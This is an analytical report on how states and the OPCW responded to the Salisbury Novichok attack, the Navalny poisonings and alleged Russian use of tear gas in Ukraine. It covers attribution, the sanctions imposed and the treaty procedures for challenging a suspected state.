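This time the experts attended the autopsy and took tissue samples. They returned in August for a sample from the bottle, which was 97 to 98 per cent pure. According to the OPCW's second *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), it was the same chemical as in Salisbury, but the experts could not tell whether it came from the same batch. Nobody knew how the bottle had been stored, and the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture. British scientists, who had more time, later judged it highly likely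 that both came from the same batch.

### Britain's case against Russia

Wilson set out the British case to the Council on 18 April 2018, arguing that only Russia had the technical means, the operational experience and the motive. Soviet scientists had developed Novichoks, and Britain said that within the previous decade Russia had made and stockpiled small quantities of them. Britain also said Russia had investigated ways of delivering nerve agents, including putting them on door handles. A British inquiry had found in 2016 that Russian agents probably killed Alexander Litvinenko, another former Russian intelligence officer, with radioactive polonium on the orders of the Russian security service. As for motive, Skripal had betrayed the GRU, whose hackers had targeted his daughter's email accounts in 2013.

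At that stage, the case against Russia was circumstantial. The most damaging claims, about stockpiles and door handles, relied on intelligence that Britain did not publish, so other governments had to trust Britain or use their own intelligence. The chemistry only partly supported the case. Hughes later heard that a modern, well-equipped laboratory could perhaps make such an agent, but that reaching this purity safely would be very difficult without a state's facilities. Other states could also lawfully hold small amounts to test their defences.

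Detectives then found much stronger evidence. Two men using the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov had flown from Moscow to London on 2 March. They travelled to Salisbury on each of the next two days and went close to Skripal's house four times. They were near the house at about midday on the Sunday, the most likely time for someone to have put the poison on the door handle, and flew back to Moscow that evening.

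British prosecutors announced charges against both men in September 2018 and authorised charges against a third, known as Sergey Fedotov, three years later. Hughes concluded that all three names were aliases and that the men belonged to Unit 29155 of the GRU. Petrov and Boshirov told the Russian channel RT that they had visited as tourists. But to reach Skripal's residential street from the station, they had to walk away from the city centre.

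### Russia's denials and its proposal for a joint investigation

Russia denied any involvement and complained about Britain's refusal to give it access to the samples and the Skripals. Before the OPCW finished its work, the Russian embassy in London said Russia would accept the results only if Russian experts took part.

On 4 April 2018 the Council met at Russia's request to consider a Russian proposal for a joint British and Russian investigation. Russia needed the votes of two-thirds of the 41 members (Security Council Report, 2018), or 28. It got six, with 15 members against and 17 abstaining (UK government, *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia’s proposals at OPCW*). Russia would have been five votes short even if every abstaining member had supported it. China, Azerbaijan, Sudan, Algeria and Iran supported Russia (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails to Muster Support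 for Joint Inquiry Into England Spy Poisoning*, 2018).

An accused state has a legitimate interest in testing the evidence against it. But a joint investigation would have let Russia, the main suspect, take part in the inquiry, and giving it samples would have risked tampering or misrepresentation. Independent analysis by the designated laboratories was a better way to test the evidence. Skripal did not want consular help from Russia, which had imprisoned him, and his daughter publicly declined it.

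In a statement circulated by the United Nations (2018), Russia also accused Britain of restricting what the OPCW's experts could put in the public summary, which ran to only a page and a half. The complaint has some force because the public could not check the details, but it is weaker coming from Russia, which had received the full report.

Russia also made claims about the chemistry. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that one of the laboratories had detected BZ, an incapacitating agent not found in Russian arsenals, but none of the four laboratories found BZ in the samples from Salisbury. Hughes traced the claim to a misunderstanding about a related chemical, which the OPCW had added to material it sent the laboratories to check their work.

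Hughes also took seriously the suggestion that Britain had staged the attack. He accepted Russia's minor points that Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had overstated both a remark by President Vladimir Putin about traitors and the scope of a Russian law on operations abroad. But to stage the attack, British officials would have had to frame two Russian visitors whose trip to Salisbury they could not have predicted, and count on the men walking to Skripal's neighbourhood repeatedly. Hughes was sure there had been no such plot.

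While the organisation was working on the case, Dutch military intelligence reported catching GRU officers near the OPCW's headquarters, trying to hack into its computers. Hughes had not examined the evidence and drew no firm conclusion, but saw no obvious reason for the Dutch to invent the story.

### The expulsion of 153 diplomats

Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats on 14 March 2018, describing them as undeclared intelligence officers. On 26 March the United States expelled 60 and closed Russia's consulate in Seattle. Fourteen EU countries announced expulsions the same day, most expelling between one and four people. In total, 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025), a notice from 5 Essex, a barristers' chambers whose members worked on the inquiry.

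Most of these governments acted 22 days after the attack, more than two weeks before the OPCW published its results. Relying on Britain's assessment and their own intelligence let them respond quickly, but it also meant that they punished Russia before any international body had confirmed even which chemical was involved.

Losing intelligence officers in so many capitals at once hurt Russia, but the damage was limited because the United States let Russia apply to fill the vacant posts with new people. Russia also expelled Western diplomats in similar numbers and closed the American consulate in St Petersburg, so the countries that punished it were hurt too.

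### Two rounds of American sanctions

The US Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991 requires a first round of sanctions once the US government determines that another government has used chemical or biological weapons in violation of international law, or lethal ones against its own people. The determination does not require an OPCW finding. A second round must follow after three months unless the president certifies that the offender has stopped using the weapons, has given reliable assurances that it will not use them again, and will allow outside inspectors in.

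The US government made its determination against Russia on 6 August 2018, five months after the attack, and announced it two days later. The law firm Covington (2018) notes that the determination was based on the attempt to kill the Skripals. The State Department issued the formal notice, *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Russia* (2018), on 27 August, when the first sanctions took effect.

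According to Brown Cripps and Dykhouse, the law prescribes five measures for the first round, and the government waived some of them in whole or in part. The measures cover foreign aid, arms sales, finance for arms sales, government credit, and exports of technology sensitive to national security. Thompson Hine, another law firm, reports that the ban on aid had exceptions for food and urgent humanitarian help. The United States gave Russia little aid and sold it hardly any weapons, so the export controls were the main measure with practical effect.

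The Secretary of State found on 2 November 2018 that Russia had not met the conditions for avoiding the second round of sanctions, but did not decide to impose them until 29 March 2019. They took effect on 26 August 2019, almost ten months after the three-month deadline. Covington describes a similar delay in an earlier case against North Korea, when the government let the second-round deadline pass without acting.

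For the second round, the law requires at least three measures from a list of six. The US State Department's *Imposition of Additional Sanctions on Russia Under the Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2019) sets out the government's choices and the waivers that came with them:

| Measure | What took effect |
|---|---|
| Loans and aid from international financial institutions | The United States had to oppose all such help for Russia |
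| American bank loans to the Russian government | Banks could not lend to it in currencies other than the rouble or buy its new non-rouble bonds directly from it, but other lending remained legal |
| Exports of all remaining goods and technology except food | Officials would normally refuse licences for chemical and biological items going to state-owned or state-funded enterprises, but most other trade continued under the existing rules |

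Without the waivers, the export measure would have stopped almost all American sales to Russia except food. The waivers exempted sales to commercial customers, parts needed for passenger aircraft safety, space cooperation, and American companies' subsidiaries in Russia. The 1991 law is still more automatic than Article XII of the Convention, because a finding by the US government alone is enough to start the process and no vote by other countries can stop it. But that government can also delay the penalties and waive most of their effect, as it did in this case.

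### The EU's sanctions regime for chemical weapons

The European Union created a sanctions regime specifically for chemical weapons on 15 October 2018. Member governments can list people and organisations anywhere in the world that develop, make or use chemical weapons, or help others do so. Those listed cannot enter the EU, their assets there are frozen, and nobody in the EU may provide them with funds. Previously, the EU had mostly dealt with such cases through sanctions on a particular country, such as Syria. Under the new regime, it can punish individuals without first agreeing on measures against their country, although every member government must still consent to each listing.

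The EU made the first listings on 21 January 2019, ten and a half months after the attack. They covered nine people and one organisation. Four of the nine were from the GRU. Two were the men who had travelled to Salisbury, whose real names the EU gave as Anatoliy Chepiga and Alexander Mishkin, and the other two were the agency's head, Igor Kostyukov, and its deputy head, Vladimir Alexeyev. The remaining five people were Syrian officials, and the organisation was the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which the EU held responsible for developing Syria's chemical weapons.

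An asset freeze probably has little effect on a serving intelligence officer unless he keeps money in Europe, and the travel ban mainly stops him from visiting under his own name. The listing of the GRU's leaders mattered more politically because it attributed the attack to the agency as well as the men who carried it out.

### Novichoks on the Schedules

The OPCW's main institutional response was to change the Schedules that guide its inspectors, none of which covered Novichoks in 2018. On 2 May that year, the Director-General asked members for information on new types of nerve agents, according to the OPCW's *Salisbury Incident* page. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia made its own proposal.

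On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted the three countries' proposal and a revised version of Russia's, both by consensus. These were the first changes to the Schedules since the Convention was written, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

Novichok weapons were already illegal under the Convention's general ban, but the changes brought the listed agents under the strictest rules on declaration and inspection. A state that holds even a small amount for defensive research must now declare it and keep within tight limits. This helps inspectors monitor governments that declare what they have, but does much less to expose a secret stockpile. The decision penalised no one, and Russia could support it without admitting anything about Salisbury.

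### The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry and the sanctions on the GRU

None of the three suspects has stood trial, because Russia does not extradite its citizens. The fullest public examination of the evidence in Britain therefore came from an inquiry into Sturgess's death. It began as an inquest, but a coroner cannot take secret intelligence into account, so the government converted it into a public inquiry. Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, heard 40 witnesses in public in late 2024 and others in private in January 2025. He published his report on 4 December 2025.

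The inquiry could not convict anyone, but Hughes stated how certain he was of each finding. When he wrote that he was "sure", he meant beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of a criminal court, which is much higher than the "reasonable grounds" that OPCW investigators use for Syria. Hughes was sure that Petrov and Boshirov had put Novichok on the door handle, intending to kill Skripal, that they had brought the bottle that killed Sturgess, and that Russia had produced the Novichok.

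In the published part of his report, Hughes inferred that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Access to Novichok in Russia was probably tightly restricted. Russia had released Skripal with a presidential pardon, and officers were unlikely to overturn such a decision on their own initiative. An assassination abroad also risked serious international consequences, and Hughes accepted expert evidence that the Russian state would not run that risk without senior approval. He reasoned that this approval must have come from Putin because power in Russia is so concentrated in the president.

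The reasoning is persuasive, but the public evidence for Putin's role is less direct than the evidence against the two men in Salisbury. Hughes also considered secret material on responsibility for the attack, which outsiders cannot assess. He said Putin had "authorised" the operation, which leaves open who first proposed it. The British government went slightly further, announcing that Putin had "personally ordered" the GRU's activity in Salisbury. Gulf Daily News also reported that Putin must have ordered the attack, and that Russia still denied responsibility.

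On the day the report came out, Britain sanctioned the entire GRU and 11 people and summoned the Russian ambassador, according to the UK government's *UK cracks down on Russian intelligence agency authorised by Putin*. Eight of the 11 were cyber officers, and the government linked the GRU's hackers to the earlier targeting of Yulia Skripal. Britain listed the GRU under its general sanctions regime for Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), and partly cited GRU operations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe to justify this.

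The sanctions on the GRU came seven years and nine months after the attack. Their direct financial effect was probably small, because a spy agency is unlikely to keep much money in Britain under its own name. In July 2026 Britain also sanctioned two Russian research institutes and seven people whom it linked to Novichok and to epibatidine, the toxin it blames for Alexei Navalny's death, according to the UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny*.

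## The Navalny poisonings: the suspected state controlled the scene

After the Salisbury attack, Britain had access to the victims and the contaminated door handle, and it had a strong reason to investigate. Alexei Navalny, Russia's most prominent opposition politician, fell ill in Russia in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in 2024. Both times, other states suspected the Russian government, which also controlled the scene.

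### A patient in Berlin

On 20 August 2020 Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk, in Siberia, to Moscow. The plane made an emergency landing at Omsk, where doctors treated him for two days before an air ambulance took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. On 2 September the German government announced that a military laboratory had found a nerve agent from the Novichok group.

Navalny's transfer to Berlin allowed the OPCW to take up the case. If he had stayed in Omsk, only Russia could have requested a technical assistance visit. Once he was in a German hospital, Germany could request one, and it did so on 4 September. Two days later an OPCW team checked Navalny's identity and watched hospital staff take blood and urine samples. Germany limited the mission to these samples and gave the team no other information.

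The OPCW reported on 6 October that two designated laboratories had found signs of a nerve agent that resembled the Novichoks on Schedule 1 but was not on the Schedules. The Arms Control Association's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) notes that using it as a weapon was still illegal because the general ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

Laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden had reached the same result, making five in all. Russia nevertheless kept asking whether the chemical had entered Navalny's body after he left the country. The best evidence against this is that he was already seriously ill on a Russian domestic flight. Maire (2022), in *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, cited ample medical evidence that he was poisoned before he fell ill.

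German experts also found traces of the same substance on a water bottle from Navalny's hotel room in Tomsk. The bottle is weaker evidence because his colleague Maria Pevchikh brought it to Berlin and no police force had sealed it.

Russia said that the doctors in Omsk had found no poison, and complained that Germany had kept the chemical's formula out of the published summary and would not let the OPCW give Russia the full report. The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the similar one about Salisbury, because Britain had sent its full report to every member. Germany had good reason not to publish the structure of an unlisted nerve agent, but that reason applied less to sharing it with Russia, which was suspected of having made the agent.

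The OPCW's experts did not say who had poisoned Navalny. A joint investigation by the news outlets The Insider and Bellingcat later implicated officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021).

### The visit to Russia that never took place

On 1 October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to send experts. Arias replied the next day that a team could leave at short notice, according to the OPCW (2020). The two sides exchanged letters until March 2021, but no team went.

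Arias and Russia disagreed about consent and legal immunity, according to letters the OPCW (2020) published at Russia's request. Arias wanted Navalny's consent before OPCW staff looked at his medical records and samples. Russia answered that its criminal procedure code let investigators proceed without it. Arias also wanted an agreement giving the team legal immunity, like those Britain and Germany had signed for OPCW visits. Russia thought this unnecessary because OPCW inspectors had worked in the country for years, but Arias pointed out that their immunities did not cover technical assistance visits.

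The main dispute was over who would test the samples. Russia wanted its own specialists and the OPCW's experts to study the remaining Omsk samples together at a state laboratory in St Petersburg. The Secretariat had never done this on a technical assistance visit. It offered instead to send any samples it received from Russia to designated laboratories immediately.

Russia (2021) argued that these visits have no standard terms and that the state asking for help decides what it needs. That is a reasonable argument about the scope of a visit, but joint testing, like the joint investigation Russia proposed after Salisbury, would have let the main suspect handle the evidence. If the Omsk samples were clean, as Russia said, it could easily have shown this by sending some of them to The Hague.

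A successful visit would still have identified only the chemical. Only Russia could have invoked paragraph 20 of the June 2018 decision to request help finding the culprit, and the Secretariat's own power to attribute attacks was limited to Syria.

### What Article IX allows

Other members still had the procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, which let them question a state they suspect and, if necessary, send inspectors to it. They can choose among several steps:

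| Step | Who can start it | Time limits and votes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions to another member | Any member | Answer due within 10 days |
| Questions through the Council | Any member | Council forwards them within 24 hours; answer due within 10 days |
| Group of experts to examine the available information | The Council, if the state that asked finds the answer inadequate | No fixed limit |
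| Special session of the Council | The state that asked, if still dissatisfied | 28 of 41 votes to recommend measures |
| Special session of the Conference | Any member, after 60 days or if the matter is urgent | A third of all members must support the request |
| Challenge inspection | Any member, at any time | Council has 12 hours to stop it |

A state that is asked direct questions must provide enough information to answer the concern and explain how that information resolves it. But the accused government writes the answer, and at this stage no outside body rules on whether that answer is sufficient.

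Russia was the first to use Article IX in the Navalny case. On 23 September 2020 it gave Germany ten days to hand over its test results and samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. Germany replied on 2 October, and Russia called the reply unsatisfactory.

### Forty-five states ask four questions

On 5 October 2021 Britain sent Russia four questions on behalf of 45 states. The states asked what Russia had done about the poisoning in light of its treaty obligations, what its inquiries had found, what it would do next, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood (summarised in Meier and Kelle, 2021). Russia had until 15 October to answer.

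The 45 states relied on Article VII, which requires each member to enforce the ban within its own territory, and did not accuse Russia of using a chemical weapon. Russia could therefore have replied by opening a credible criminal investigation without admitting that its own agents were responsible. Meier and Kelle saw this as a way for Russia to save face.

Russia replied two days later with questions and a 235-page document, mostly correspondence and news articles. It asked who had accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin, what part Pevchikh had played, why there were traces of chemicals on the water bottle, and why the formula was still secret. It gave Germany, France and Sweden until 16 October to answer and sent Britain a copy (Russia, 2021).

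All four replied on 18 October. Germany said Russia's document did not answer the 45 states' questions (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). France said it was up to Russia to investigate a crime committed on its territory against its own citizen. Sweden referred questions about the formula to Germany. On 2 November Russia dismissed the four replies as "bereft of substance".

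Some of Russia's questions were legitimate, particularly the one about the formula. But Russia could interview hotel staff in Tomsk and examine the aircraft without knowing the name of a passenger on an air ambulance. The UK (2021) told the Conference it was not credible that Russia could not investigate a poisoning on its own soil.

The 45 states repeated their questions on 5 November, and Britain passed them on to the United Nations later that month. The UN General Assembly's *Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* condemned the use of a toxic chemical against Navalny "in the Russian Federation", wording that identifies the location but not the attacker.

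After Navalny's death in 2024, 47 States Parties said in their *Joint Statement on the Tragic Death of Aleksey Navalny* that Russia had sent no substantive answer since November 2021, and they again urged it to reply. Liberia, Colombia and Honduras had joined in asking the 2021 questions, but no African or Latin American state signed the 2024 statement.

The states that asked the questions appear never to have taken them to the Council, although any one of them could have. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) had expected them to feel pressure to follow through to avoid looking weak. A special session of the Conference would have been harder to arrange, because a third of the member states must support calling one. At the 2021 annual session, 55 states joined a statement on the poisoning, ten fewer than that threshold.

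### Why nobody asked for a challenge inspection

Any of the 45 states could also have requested a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory, military site or other location, and Russia would have had no right to refuse. Inspectors can arrive at a state's border with as little as 12 hours' notice. The state may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the treaty, but it must give inspectors enough access to establish the relevant facts.

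The Council could hardly have stopped a challenge inspection of Russia. It can cancel one only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so if Britain had made the request while both countries sat on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have had to vote to cancel the inspection.

Yet no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*. The procedure suits a search for factories and stockpiles, which are hard to hide, but making enough nerve agent for assassinations takes only a small laboratory. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told RFE/RL that Russia had had plenty of time to clean its sites. The accusers would have needed to know exactly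 where to take samples, and acting on such precise intelligence could have exposed its source.

If the inspectors had found nothing, Russia could have presented their report as proof of its innocence. The Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and can consider making it pay some of the costs. Meier and Kelle warned that Russia might retaliate with requests of its own or threaten to leave the Convention.

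These are good reasons not to pick a laboratory on a hunch, but they are less convincing as reasons never to use the procedure. A refusal by Russia would itself have broken the treaty, and that breach would have been much easier to prove than an FSB operation. Inspectors might also have gone to the hospital in Omsk, where doctors were known to have taken samples. By October 2021 Russia would have had more than a year to replace or discard the samples, so the request would have been most useful in the first weeks after the poisoning.

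### Sanctions for the 2020 poisoning

The European Union imposed sanctions on 15 October 2020, eight weeks after the poisoning and nine days after the OPCW published its summary. It responded much faster than it had after Salisbury because it already had a sanctions regime for chemical weapons and laboratory results from an international body.

The EU imposed sanctions on six senior officials, including the FSB's director, Alexander Bortnikov, and Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy head of the presidential administration. It also sanctioned GosNIIOKhT, the state chemical research institute linked to the Novichok programme. Britain sanctioned the same people and institute. By March 2026 the EU had sanctioned 14 Russians and one organisation over the case, according to *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026).

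The United States waited until March 2021 to sanction seven senior officials, including Bortnikov, and several research institutes. It imposed more sanctions on 20 August 2021, the first anniversary of the poisoning, and Britain sanctioned seven FSB officers the same day.

Sanctioning the director of the FSB came close to publicly accusing the Russian state, which the OPCW had not done. The sanctions probably had as little direct effect as the Salisbury sanctions, and none of these measures required Russia to answer other states' questions or admit an inspector.

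### A death in prison and a frog toxin

Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021, and police arrested him on arrival. He died on 16 February 2024 in an Arctic penal colony while serving a 19-year sentence. The Russian authorities said he had become ill after a walk and died of natural causes.

Two years later, on 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from Navalny. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says the tests "conclusively confirmed" its presence and that poisoning was "highly likely" to have killed him.

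Epibatidine is a toxin in the skin of some South American frogs, and chemists can also make it. It can cause seizures, paralysis and respiratory failure. The toxicologist Ismail Efendiev said a lethal dose might be only hundredths or thousandths of a gram, and that the toxin breaks down slowly in the body, which makes it easier to detect.

Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026) cites a report by The Insider that biological samples from Navalny were smuggled out of Russia. Attas told the Council in March that the samples came from Navalny's remains. The public account leaves out who took them, when, and how they travelled. In 2025 his widow, Yulia Navalnaya, said that two laboratories had found poison, according to the Associated Press in WYSU's *5 European nations say Alexei Navalny was poisoned and blame the Kremlin* (2026).

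The five countries' laboratories agreed, which makes an analytical mistake unlikely. Their agreement does not rule out contamination or tampering before the samples reached them, because they would all have tested the same spoiled material. In 2020 OPCW staff watched nurses draw the blood and kept control of it from then on. No independent body did that in 2024. The five governments may know enough about how the samples were handled on the way to the laboratories to be confident in them, but they have published neither that information nor the amount of toxin they found.

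If the samples are genuine, the epibatidine in them is very hard to explain innocently. It does not occur naturally in Russia, and a prisoner in the Arctic had no ordinary way of coming across it. The prison authorities controlled his food, medicine and visitors, which points to the Russian state more strongly than the chemistry does.

Experts disagree about who could have made the toxin, epibatidine. Efendiev said only government laboratories could produce it. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, thought an ordinary chemical laboratory had probably made it. If Blum is right, the toxin's presence proves little about who made it, and the case against the government depends mainly on the government's control of the prison. The published evidence also does not identify who gave Navalny the poison or which official ordered the poisoning.

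### Which treaty covers epibatidine

Russia called the accusations "absurd insinuations" in a note to the OPCW and argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's ambassador to the organisation, said toxins are covered only by the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, a separate 1972 treaty.

The argument is wrong because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so a poison from a frog counts in the same way as one from a factory. Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from marine algae. Epibatidine is not on the Schedules, but the Convention also covers unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, when they are used as weapons.

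Whether the treaty allows a use of epibatidine still depends on the purpose. Scientists may study it as a possible painkiller, but murdering a prisoner is not a permitted purpose. The treaty also allows some uses of chemicals for law enforcement, but Russia has not relied on that exception and could hardly do so while maintaining that Navalny died naturally.

Blum told Meduza that any toxic chemical can formally fall under the Convention, although he thought epibatidine too difficult and expensive to make for battlefield use. The definition in Article II does not require a chemical to be useful in battle.

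Tarabrin is right that the 1972 treaty applies too. It bans making or keeping toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Its articles do not expressly prohibit use, but its members declared in 1996 that using a toxin as a weapon effectively violates it. Under Article XIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, nothing in that convention weakens members' duties under the 1972 treaty.

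The choice of treaty matters because the 1972 treaty has no equivalent of the OPCW. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* explains that the treaty can be enforced only through a complaint to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The accusers would also have to submit all the evidence they could, and Russia would see it. Russia's argument about toxins would therefore leave the matter to the Security Council, as would its 2018 claim that attribution belonged there.

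### What governments did during the rest of 2026

The five countries' ambassadors wrote to the Director-General on 14 February to report a Russian breach of the Convention. The letter does not appear to have been a formal request under Article IX, so it set no deadline and did not oblige the Council to act. At the Council's March session, Attas, speaking for the EU, urged Russia to answer the concerns about both poisonings.

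As of early December 2026, the OPCW does not appear to have opened an investigation into Navalny's death or made any finding on it. The five states could still ask the Secretariat to have their remaining samples tested, as Germany did in 2020. Designated laboratories could confirm the toxin, but the OPCW could not verify how the samples had left the prison. The request would not be unusual, since the OPCW has accepted samples that Ukraine collected itself.

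The sanctions again came from governments acting outside the OPCW. Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, said on 15 February that Britain was considering more sanctions, according to Arab News' *UK eyes Russia sanctions after Navalny poisoning findings* (2026). The EU imposed the first new sanctions on 3 July, four and a half months after the announcement, listing six Russians: Igor Babkin, Sergey Galan, Olga Yudina and Aleksey Aksyonov of the Signal Scientific Centre, a state research institute; Irina Derevyagina of GosNIIOKhT; and Mikhail Gutsalyuk, a colonel at a military academy. This brought the number of people sanctioned under the EU's chemical weapons regime to 31, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (2026).

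The reasons in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/1542* (2026) rest largely on the scientists' research into epibatidine. Four of the six worked at the Signal centre and had published on how to make the toxin. This is useful evidence that Russian state chemists knew how to produce it, but it does not show that any of the six made the dose that killed Navalny. The case against Derevyagina looks weakest, because the EU inferred from two papers on epibatidine's clinical applications and testing that she was helping to develop a weapon.

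Britain followed on 6 July, the day before the Council met in The Hague. It targeted seven people and two new institutions, the Signal centre and a military medicine institute known as GNIII VM. The seven included the heads of both institutions, Artur Zhirov and Sergei Chepur, and Vladimir Kondratyev, a director at GosNIIOKhT who had co-written a paper on testing epibatidine, according to the UK government. Others had worked on Novichok. None of the seven was among the six people newly listed by the EU, so the two rounds covered 13 people.

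## Why Russia has not been suspended

The Conference can suspend a member under Article XII only after the Council has made a demand with a deadline, the member has missed the deadline, and the Council has recommended action. In Syria's case, the Council relied on an OPCW report that named the Syrian air force. In the cases where states accuse Russia, the OPCW has identified the chemicals but not who used them.

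| Step | Syria | Russia, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW identifies the chemical | Sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah | Nerve agents in Britain and in Navalny's 2020 samples; tear gas in Ukraine |
| OPCW names the state responsible | April 2020 | No |
| Council sets a deadline | July 2020 | No |
| Council recommends action to the Conference | July 2020 | No |
| Conference votes on suspension | April 2021 | No |

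The legal obstacle to suspending Russia is that the Council has not made demands of it. Article XII does not require an OPCW report identifying the culprit, so the Council could make those demands based on a British inquiry or a Ukrainian investigation. But the lack of such a report is a political obstacle, because undecided governments want an impartial finding they can cite, and the Secretariat has a mandate to produce one only for Syria.

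### Tear gas on the Ukrainian front

The war in Ukraine is testing whether the OPCW can deal with a powerful member. The alleged chemical attacks are continuing, and Ukraine, which wants the OPCW's help, controls many of the sites.

Most of the evidence concerns CS, a tear gas that police may use but soldiers may not use in combat. According to Ukraine (2026), Russian forces drop CS grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where they are easy targets for ordinary weapons.

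The OPCW has reported on three technical assistance visits, all concerning incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Each time, two designated laboratories tested the samples independently.

| Report | Incident | Where the laboratories found CS or related compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2024 | Illinka, 20 September 2024 | A grenade and the soil beside it |
| 14 February 2025 | Three incidents in October 2024 | Four grenades, three soil samples and two plant samples |
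| 20 June 2025 | Mariivka, 28 February 2025 | Two grenades, soil and plants near them, and traces on a drone |

On the third visit, the experts came close to identifying a culprit but did not name one. A Ukrainian border guard at Mariivka had intercepted the video feed of an approaching drone. In it he recognised the power lines that cross the Dnieper between his post and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant on the opposite bank. His commander decided to shoot at the drone when it was about 30 metres away. It came down and burned, and the guards found two gas grenades beside it.

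The OPCW team interviewed six people, checked the dates on photographs and phone messages, and confirmed an unbroken chain of custody for seven samples that Ukraine had collected. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) includes a map that shows the land across the river as under the control of "the opposing side". This clearly means Russia, but the team's task was to evaluate the samples.

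The visits have two limits as evidence. Ukrainian investigators took the samples, so the OPCW relies on Ukrainian witnesses and records for the first hours after each incident. The three reports also cover only five incidents. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says Ukraine counts about 14,000, including 3,000 in which troops needed medical attention. In July 2025 Ukraine (2025) told the Council that the overwhelming majority of its recorded cases involved munitions of unspecified types. The laboratory results make the general allegation believable, but they cannot confirm a total of about 14,000.

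Other governments accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is more harmful than tear gas. The United States said in May 2024 that Russian forces had used both. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russia's use of chloropicrin was widespread, and the Dutch government linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical attacks. These claims rest largely on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. The OPCW's three reports confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, but not chloropicrin.

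### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

Russia denies using banned chemicals and says Ukraine is the offender. In October 2024, the Russian Ministry of Defence described the OPCW's training of Ukrainian specialists and its gift of chemical detectors as help in faking evidence (*Kiev regime's preparing for chemical weapon fraud*, 2024). In November 2024, Russia wrote to the OPCW that the investigation confirmed only Ukraine's use of riot control agents, according to FDD (2024).

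After the second visit, Russia alleged discrepancies in the report and questioned the chain of custody, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. The Secretariat corrected that report in March 2025, but the correction made the finding slightly stronger. A laboratory had detected CS itself in one soil sample, but the original text mentioned only a chemical that CS breaks down into (OPCW, 2025). Russia's mission told TASS that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis.

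At the Conference in November 2026, Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, accused Western states of sending Ukraine military supplies "of a chemical profile". Ukraine had told the Council in 2025 that its forces used no riot control agents. The OPCW has not confirmed Russia's allegations, and Russia now expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The visit would be a fair test of the allegations, provided that Russia lets designated laboratories analyse the samples, which it would not agree to in the Navalny case.

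### The first use of paragraph 20

On 17 November 2026 the Secretariat circulated a Ukrainian report that blamed Russian troops for the Illinka attack. Ukraine had investigated the attack with the Secretariat's technical help under paragraph 20 of the June 2018 decision, which no state had used before.

The investigators concluded that a Mavic 3 drone dropped a CS grenade on a border guard post at about 16:30 on 20 September 2024. They placed the drone's operator on the Russian-occupied bank of the Dnieper, near the nuclear plant. They traced the grenade to a Russian state manufacturer, which made it in the second quarter of 2024, and from there to an arsenal of the Russian armed forces. BlackSeaNews' *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* reports these findings.

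The Secretariat trained Ukrainian specialists in its procedures and later assessed how they had applied them. It found that their sampling, handling of digital evidence and chain of custody met its standards, but it did not endorse their conclusions.

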